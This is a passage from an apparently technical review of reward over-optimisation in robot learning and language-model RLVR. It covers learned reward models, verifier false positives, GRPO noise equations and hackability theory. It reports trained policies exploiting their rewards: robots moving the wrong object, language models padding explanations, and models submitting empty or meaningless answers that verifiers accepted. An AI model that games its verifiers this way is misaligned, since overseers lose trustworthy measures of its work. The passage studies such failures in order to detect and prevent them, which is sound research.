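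After the real training runs, the shares were about 27%, 25% and 48%, close to the row for β = 0.5. This β is fitted, because the training algorithm limited the size of each update instead of applying an explicit penalty. Luo and colleagues did a more careful calculation, using a separate score for each of the 512 initial attempts and choosing β to match the measured rise in reward. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The gap may arise because training can produce new behaviour, while reweighting can only change how often the policy repeats what it already does.

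Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

### When success falls

The table above gives every attempt in a class the same score, so strong enough optimisation always favours successes. Real scores vary within each class, and strong optimisation favours whichever class has the highest individual scores.

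Suppose every success still scores 0.64, but half of the wrong-object failures score 0.90 and the other half 0.32. The failures' mean score is still 0.61, and at β = 1 the shares hardly differ from those in the table. But at β = 0.05, an attempt that scores 0.90 gets about 181 (e^5.2) times the weight of a success, and wrong-object failures outnumber successes by about 74 to 1.

Luo and colleagues produced this outcome in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In two runs on the drawer task, with 64 test attempts each, the selector settled on the sequences with the highest Robometer scores.

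| Selector | Mean Robometer score | Successes out of 128 | Wrong-object failures out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.33 | 22 | 22 |
| Trained with Robometer | 0.79 | 8 | 107 |
| Trained with the completion signal | 0.60 | 112 | 1 |

This is over-optimisation, and a team that measured the success rate would notice it.

The restricted experiment covered 20 training runs across both tasks, two training algorithms and two learned rewards. The rewards were Robometer and an older model that measures how similar an image is to a sentence. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the runs. They did not increase in any of the six drawer runs with the older model, so a learned reward doesn't always have this effect. Where the reweighting formula applied, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in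 success.

### A check before training

The formula uses only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so a team can apply it before training begins. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

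The check used between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. For the drawer task, they compared the scores of wrong-object failures with those of all attempts, because training could turn any attempt into a wrong-object failure. RoboReward also failed the check, giving wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.95 and all attempts 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. On videos of the real robot's initial policy, Robometer's mean scores were 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

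The stacking task needs a different comparison. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the red cube half the time and the decoy the other half, and it mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. If it moved toward one position, it stacked whichever cube was there more often and the other less often. Decoy stacks competed with correct stacks, so the check compared the scores of those two outcomes.

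Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used. With a near-red decoy, the effect of position was larger than the difference in score between the cubes. So Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the red cube was there. They also predicted no increase when training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer scored blue stacks so low that, on average, the position with the red cube scored higher. They made all three predictions before training.

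| Placement | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, correct stacks | Decoy stacks before training | Decoy stacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% | 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | About 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the second placement, training raised success to 88%, even though Robometer favored one position regardless of the instruction. A team that tested only this placement might conclude that Robometer could identify the red cube, a mistake that swapping the cubes would reveal.

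The result also depends on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, while the average over all attempts was 0.34. The comparison used for the drawer task would therefore have predicted more decoy stacks, but they disappeared. Luo and colleagues knew which outcomes competed because they had studied what the initial policy did when they swapped the cubes. A team with a new task would need to do similar work.

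The check's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and seven of them were made before training. This is good support for the rule, but the nine sets involve only two tasks and three initial policies, so they aren't nine independent tests.

The check also covers only the kinds of failure that a team thinks to label, and wrong-object failures are one of several kinds that can look like progress. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) reports that Robometer gave 0.77 to a failed pouring attempt, apparently because the cup moved in the right way. The initial policy must also produce the failure often enough to measure. If it occurs once in a thousand attempts, 512 attempts have a 60% chance of containing no example.

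On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos and label them. A vision-language model would be a risky substitute because it may share the reward model's errors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that such models tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Removing the credit for moving the wrong object

A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. In the runs from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures rose with success at every checkpoint, so stopping earlier would have reduced the increase in successes as well as the increase in failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave successes a higher score under the wrong instruction than under the right one.

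Their main solution changes the images instead of the reward model. After each attempt, the simulator revisits the moment each of the eight frames was captured and returns every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were, renders the frames again and gives them to the same frozen Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt appears to have achieved little.

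The mean score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase, and they did not increase during training.

| Task and reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, initial policy | 17% | 14% |
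| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 31% | 16% |
| Stacking, initial policy | 19% | 20% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 82% | 0% |

The stacking figures are for the placement in which ordinary Robometer training had raised the rate of decoy stacks to 69%. On the real robot, drawer policies trained in simulation with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, close to the 10.0% for policies trained with the completion signal.

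Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back gave no improvement, so the improvement depends on the reset. A simpler rule, which removed the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, also failed. Of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, 85 had moved another drawer at least that far. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

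Re-rendering neither rewards nor penalizes moving other objects, so it tolerates such nudges. This would be a weakness where side effects matter. A robot that opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass would get full reward, because the new images would show the glass standing. Re-rendering would also be unsuitable for an instruction such as "clear the table", which doesn't name the objects that have to move.

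The method requires a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, so it can't correct rewards during training on a physical robot. One alternative is to label some attempts and train a separate success classifier. Luo and colleagues did this for the drawer task with 384 labelled attempts, many of them from policies trained on earlier rewards. When they started from the second initial policy and used only the classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement.

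Another option, which Luo and colleagues recommend, is to train the reward model on examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 already uses edited images of this kind. In one comparison on three simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that adding edited examples, which also included other failures and harmless changes, raised the policies' average success rate from 72.2% to 80.6%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer with several kinds of failure data and raised average success on three real tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source of the failures. Their simulated failures included missed grasps and early releases, but not actions on the wrong object. Neither team reports wrong-object failures separately, so the higher success rates don't show that these failures became less common.

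## Answer verifiers in language-model training

A language model learning to solve mathematics or programming problems usually gets one reward per answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round works like this:

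1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

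If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts. A false positive has the most influence when it is the only answer that passes, because it then gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

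### Rule checkers and model verifiers

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and uses hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on mathematical answers from a strong open model. Over 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. A typical error is rejecting "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". These errors were more common with stronger models, because they solved questions with more complicated answers.

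A model verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. It can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, but it accepts more wrong ones. In one comparison by Gupta and Joshi, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Many systems therefore use a hybrid, which runs the model only on answers the rules reject. Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

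Not every program errs towards rejection. Tests for code tend to accept wrong programs, because a handful of inputs can't expose every bug.

### What independent errors do

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever they contain. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average, its true-positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one earns 0.3, the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference,

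J = TPR − FPR = 0.6,

is the factor that multiplied the true reward in the earlier formula for random errors.

If the model answers correctly 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Correct answers earn 0.48 more than this average, and wrong ones earn 0.12 less. Training therefore favours correct answers, as in the earlier example of random errors, even though wrong answers receive more than half of the rewards.

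GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which is 0.49 here. The gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ = 1.22, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier, so at this point in training the model learns about half as fast as it would with perfect verdicts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this argument into an equation for the whole training run. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and η the size of each training step. Then

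dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]² C,

apart from terms of order η². C is a positive number, at most 2, that depends on how the model's answers are spread over different ways of solving the problem. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because learning needs both correct and wrong answers to compare. The other arises because probabilities near 0 or 1 change slowly when the model's internal scores change.

Every factor except J is positive when p, the probability of a wrong answer, is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p does not change on average, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. In this model, as long as J stays above zero, verifier noise changes how quickly training reaches its final accuracy but not what that accuracy is.

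The result holds only if the steps are small compared with GRPO's limits on each update, each group comes from the current policy, and the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. The model must also sometimes answer correctly before training, and there must be no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, p settles between its initial value and 0, and a smaller J leaves it closer to the initial value, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

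Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 programming problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows its success rate after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
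| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results clearly change direction around J = 0. The two rows with J = 0.3 also show that false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the equation explains why. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. The real advantage should be smaller, because about 73% of groups of eight would contain no reward with the false negatives. When the model's accuracy is nearly perfect, false negatives do more harm than false positives. The model's remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does.

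These runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted when small models got much more computation. But that experiment used the extra computation to generate more answers per question, whereas the theory predicts that the gap closes with more training steps.

The sign of J doesn't predict every result with random noise either. Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random share of questions in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Another model collapsed at 30%, although J was still positive, at 0.4.

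### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the reward r with an unbiased estimate of the true one:

(r − FPR) / J.

In the example, an accepted answer now gets 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A correct answer averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random errors, which makes the signal noisier.

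The forward correction instead weights each answer's contribution to the update, and needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). The weight can be FNR for an accepted answer (0.1 in the example) and FNR − 1 for a rejected one (−0.9). A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6. The gap between these averages is again J.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards flip, then removes the resulting bias.

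If errors are independent, GRPO moves in the right direction even without a correction, and Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. That can still help within a fixed training budget. But Gupta and Joshi report that when the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model's mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. They also found no test of either method against false positives that the policy can learn to produce.

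### When one kind of wrong answer always passes

Now suppose the verifier has the same overall error rates but makes a repeatable mistake. It accepts one kind of wrong answer every time and rejects all other wrong answers. It still accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Average reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.9 | +0.48 |
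| Wrong, always accepted | 24% | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, always rejected | 56% | 0 | −0.42 |

The false-positive rate is 24/80 = 0.3, so J is still 0.6, and the average reward is still 0.42. Accuracy rises at first, as training replaces the rejected answers with correct answers and wrong answers that pass. Once rejected answers are rare, the average reward lies between 0.9 and 1.0, and correct answers earn less than that average. The false-positive rate is then close to 1 and J is close to −0.1. The J measured before training does not predict this, because Rad and colleagues' equation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

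Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced such errors with a verifier for arithmetic problems that also accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. The effect on accuracy depended on what else the model wrote when it used the keyword. One keyword usually appeared with a correct step-by-step solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% when training with an accurate verifier. Another appeared with imitation program code and an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

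The conditional advantage measures this relationship as the average advantage that answers with the keyword would get from a perfect verifier. If the keyword was common before training, a negative value tended to lead to collapse and a positive value to a plateau. Rare keywords with a negative value usually disappeared, because the correct verdicts reduced their use before the model could exploit them.

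A lower false-positive rate could make the trained model less accurate. When the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right answer, the model's accuracy levelled off. When the verifier accepted close numbers only on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the model's final accuracy was lower. The model seems to have learned from the one-sided errors to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

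Repeatable false negatives were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and one of the models learned to solve the problems in Chinese.

Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough for runs that would have plateaued to improve after a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model still kept using the keyword and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

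A policy can also exploit a verifier that measures only part of what makes an answer good. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a computer system's access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could compute each explanation's true score exactly because they could list every minimal set of facts that determined each decision. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

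Another verifier checked only whether the model named the right decision. The model almost always did, so 137 of 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

### Errors shared by a group

GRPO's comparison is supposed to average out some of the verifier's noise, but eight answers to one question often have the same format and may trigger the same error. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight mathematical answers from a small model. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 would mean no association. For estimating the average error, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information as

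8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to zero for answers with written units.

Part of this correlation may come from differences between questions, as Xin points out. Suppose a verifier makes no errors on half the questions and errs on 40% of answers to the other half. Even if its errors on each question are independent, the correlation over all groups is 0.25. The correlation of 0.53 therefore doesn't show that an error on one answer makes an error on another answer to the same question more likely.

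The effect on training also depends on how the checker's errors are distributed within a group of answers. If the checker rejects every answer in a group of eight correct ones, every advantage is zero, so the only effect is wasted computation. If it accepts one format and rejects another, the model learns to use the accepted format. The harmful case is a group in which wrong answers pass and correct ones are either rejected or absent.

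### Natural false positives in code tests

The harmful case occurs with ordinary code tests, but its effect can be small. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on two sets of tests for the same 250 short Python problems. The original set had about three checks per problem, and the replacement had about 105. Zhang used the same small models, random seeds and number of steps for both, and preregistered the main analysis.

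During training, the original tests gave the main model 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stronger tests did. But on 292 new problems, the version trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The preregistered limit for a negligible difference was 1.5 points, which was generous because training raised success by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the problem set. Even a loss of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of that gain.

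Some of the extra reward went to programs without real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the replacement tests and found that 48% contained real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share with real bugs had been 69% under the first set of audit rules and fell as the rules excluded more of these other cases.

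The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of its rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and they didn't become more common in a run twice as long. On most of the problems Zhang checked, the untrained model had already given the same wrong outputs. Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 answers per problem from that model and calculated what share of the answers that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. This share predicted where false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

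In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the stronger tests rejected. This did little damage, probably because each bug passed the tests for only one problem. Egashira and colleagues' keywords worked on every problem, so the model had only one habit to learn.

Two other small models had similar patterns of false rewards. All three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps in the main comparison, so the results don't show how a stronger model would behave. In an exploratory analysis, the main model also improved 1.6 points less on new problems with weak original tests when it had trained on such tests. Five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and it didn't clearly appear in the other models.

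### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

Trained verifiers are more likely to have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on many questions. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with different verifiers and checked the rewards against GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders. The model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when trained with a rule-based checker alone, and 57.3% when the checker was combined with a general-purpose language model of 1.5 billion parameters.

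They then fine-tuned the small language model on labelled verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of correct answers accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with this better verifier scored only 55.6% at its best checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of it began to diverge and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers with almost no content, or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

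Huang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses directly by writing 13 types of deceptive answer and testing whether each verifier accepted them. The table gives the range over six representative types.

| Model verifier | Precision | Recall | Deceptive answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5–26% | No |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11–35% | Yes |
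| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0–1% | No |

The general model also accepted many deceptive answers, but the policy didn't exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it, so a successful run doesn't show that a verifier is safe with a more capable policy.

xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The other two are generative verifiers and write out their reasoning first, which gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the result. During training, the reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. It was also larger and more accurate than the verifier that failed, so the training run doesn't isolate the effect of the direct verdict. The deception tests give better evidence. A version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters had the same recall as the fine-tuned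 verifier, 0.62, but accepted less than 1% of the deceptive answers. Another generative verifier had a recall of 0.86, higher than either version of xVerify, and accepted up to 29%.

### What later verifiers changed

Better recognition of correct answers matters most when the answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model verifier became much more important on data with such answers. On ordinary mathematics problems, the improvement in the trained policy can be small. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule checker but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Another hybrid, TinyV, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%, but its developers didn't report its false-positive rate.

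Other researchers train the verifier on known exploits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for text that judges wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judges to reject it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. As with VICE's negatives, the correction covered only errors already found. A new search of the same kind found text that the fine-tuned judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

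## Whether a classifier's test accuracy predicts the trained policy

Training a policy takes hours of robot time or a lot of computation, so teams usually choose a reward model by its score on a labelled test set. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared many of their versions of Robometer this way, using 250 robot attempts that people had graded, because running reinforcement learning with every version was impractical. This method works only if reward models with better test scores also produce better policies.

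### A correlation of 0.83

The most direct evidence that test accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance, at least for robots, comes from RoboReward's simulated experiments. Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model to grade attempts from 1 to 5, with the simulator supplying the correct grades. They kept the original model and several versions from different stages of this training, and measured how far each one's grades were from the correct ones, on average, on held-out attempts. They then trained policies to convergence on three manipulation tasks, using each version's grades as the reward. The correlation between grading accuracy and policy performance was 0.83, so a linear fit would account for about 69% of the variation in performance.

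But these were mostly checkpoints of a single model, with the same architecture and the same kind of training data, so they differed mainly in how long they had trained. Most kinds of error shrink together as training goes on, so almost any measure of error would predict the policy. If the original model was far worse than the rest, that difference could also produce much of the correlation.

Choosing between two finished reward models is harder, because they may have similar average errors but make different mistakes. Suppose one judge gives grade 5 to a complete failure in 5% of attempts, and another gives a grade one point too low in 20% of attempts. Both have an average error of 0.2. A policy could learn to produce the failures that the first judge grades as successes, while the second judge's errors would probably only slow its learning. The correlation is therefore good evidence for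 training a judge further on the relevant tasks, but weaker evidence for using test error to choose between judges from different developers.

Earlier, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) also found that learned and true rewards rose together when agents were trained only on a vision-language model's reward. No over-optimisation appeared within the training budget, though it might have in a longer run.

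### How a small average error permits a useless policy

Let D(τ) be the share of test attempts of kind τ, r(τ) the true reward and r̂(τ) the learned one, both between 0 and 1. The average test error is

ε = Σ D(τ) |r̂(τ) − r(τ)|.

In the earlier example, a policy that only hid the object from the camera earned full reward without ever succeeding. If such attempts make up a thousandth of the test set, they add only 0.001 to ε. A policy can therefore be optimal for the learned reward and still be useless, even when ε is small.

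Test accuracy can guarantee a low error rate on the trained policy's attempts only if the test data covers everything the policy can do. If the classifier's overall test error is ε and every possible kind of attempt makes up at least a share δ of the test set, the error on any one kind is at most ε/δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1. For camera images, no test set comes close to this coverage.

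Regularisation can replace some of it. Suppose the test attempts come from the initial policy, and training uses a KL penalty of strength β. The best penalised policy, as derived for the drawer task, multiplies each attempt's initial probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. Since r̂ lies between 0 and 1, no attempt becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely, so the average error under the new policy is at most e^(1/β) ε. The new policy also can't earn less learned reward than the initial one, because staying unchanged would then score better. Together, these two facts mean that the true reward can fall by at most

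(1 + e^(1/β)) ε.

The table applies this to a reward model with an average error of 0.02.

| β | Largest increase in an attempt's probability | Largest possible fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 17 points |
| 0.25 | 55 times | No useful limit |

A penalty of β = 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 43% for a policy that already succeeds half the time, but the same calculation gives no guarantee for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time. Regularisation is therefore most useful when the initial policy is already good and the team has tested the reward model on that policy's own attempts. Even then, it only limits how far the success rate can fall and doesn't guarantee that it will rise.

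### Unhackable rewards

A designer might want a learned reward that can never mislead the policy, not just a limit on the loss. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this property in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable if moving from some policy to another raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

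Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans a given room, but hackable if it can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both this reward and the true one. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen always earns 0.5 under this reward and 1.5 under the true one, so this reward ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher.

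The main theorem generalises this to the set of all policies, including random ones, where two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This can be shown with mixtures of the best and worst policies, in which the agent chooses one of the two with some probability at the start of an episode. Any third policy has the same learned return as one such mixture and the same true return as another. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. This proof covers policies that can remember their initial choice, and Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state.

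The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the learned reward. For a finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently but never put two policies in opposite orders.

A classifier's accuracy has little to do with whether it is hackable. Suppose a classifier judges each attempt once and makes errors at random, with false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to less than 1. By the earlier formula for random errors, it ranks every policy correctly, even if its accuracy is only 70%. But a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time is hackable if it always accepts one kind of failure.

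Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because two policies that training would never produce are enough to make a reward hackable. The theorem shows that a guarantee for all policies is unrealistic, but not how often training goes wrong.

### False positives and false negatives

Overall accuracy also counts false positives and false negatives equally. To compare their effects, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a target position. In some runs they flipped negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability, and in others they flipped positive rewards to negative. The arm still learned when the false-negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

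Their explanation is that a false positive keeps drawing the agent back to the same wrong state. That fits repeatable errors better than random flips, which don't favour any particular state. For random flips, the rarity of success matters more. Suppose 1% of steps reach the target, the correct reward is 1 for those steps and 0 for all others, and the error rate is 20%.

| Error | Correct rewards in 100 steps | False rewards in 100 steps | Average reward at the target | Average reward elsewhere |
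|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| False positives only | 1.0 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In both cases, the target is worth 0.8 more on average than other places. But the false positives add noise to 99% of the steps, while the false negatives add it to only 1%. The imbalance in the experiment was smaller than in this example because the algorithm also trained on copies of past steps in which the goal was changed to the position reached, which made successes more common in its training data.

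Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested repeatable reward errors in game-like environments. One version of a perfect reward omitted the reward for some subgoals. Another kept them all but gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at certain wrong locations, which did more damage than the omissions. Agents trained with two learned rewards based on vision-language models scored 41% and 49% below an agent rewarded only for novelty. An agent without any extra reward scored 28% below it, so in these environments the learned rewards were worse than none. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

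Lin and colleagues eliminated false positives by giving a positive reward only when the camera image exactly matched the goal image, which made almost every success a false negative. By treating images the robot had reached as goals, they still obtained enough positive examples to train a policy that pushed a rope into shape in simulation nearly as well as one trained with the true reward. Policies rewarded instead for similarity to the goal image in a learned representation found states that scored highly without reaching the goal.

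False negatives matter more when they remove nearly all the learning signal. Suppose a policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts and can make 200. With a perfect classifier, it has an 87% chance of receiving at least one reward. If the classifier rejects 90% of successes, that chance falls to 18%. Lin and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a real robot when they used the exact-match reward without two corrections, one that added positive examples and one that discarded likely false negatives. Training eventually diverged, partly because so many rewards were wrongly negative. A classifier that rejects every kind of success the policy can currently produce would be just as harmful, even if it recognised other kinds well.

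### The over-optimisation curves

Accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't account for how far the policy will move during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this distance's effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied preference reward models rather than classifiers that recognise success. A preference reward model learns from comparisons to predict which of two written answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

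They optimised against the smaller models in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

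Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, with separate values for each method and reward model. (This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so selecting from more than about 1,400 answers would lower the gold score.

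Independent, normally distributed noise doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned score were the true reward plus such noise, a higher score would always mean a higher expected true reward, although the true reward would rise by less than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be something other than independent noise, or that the noise isn't normally distributed.

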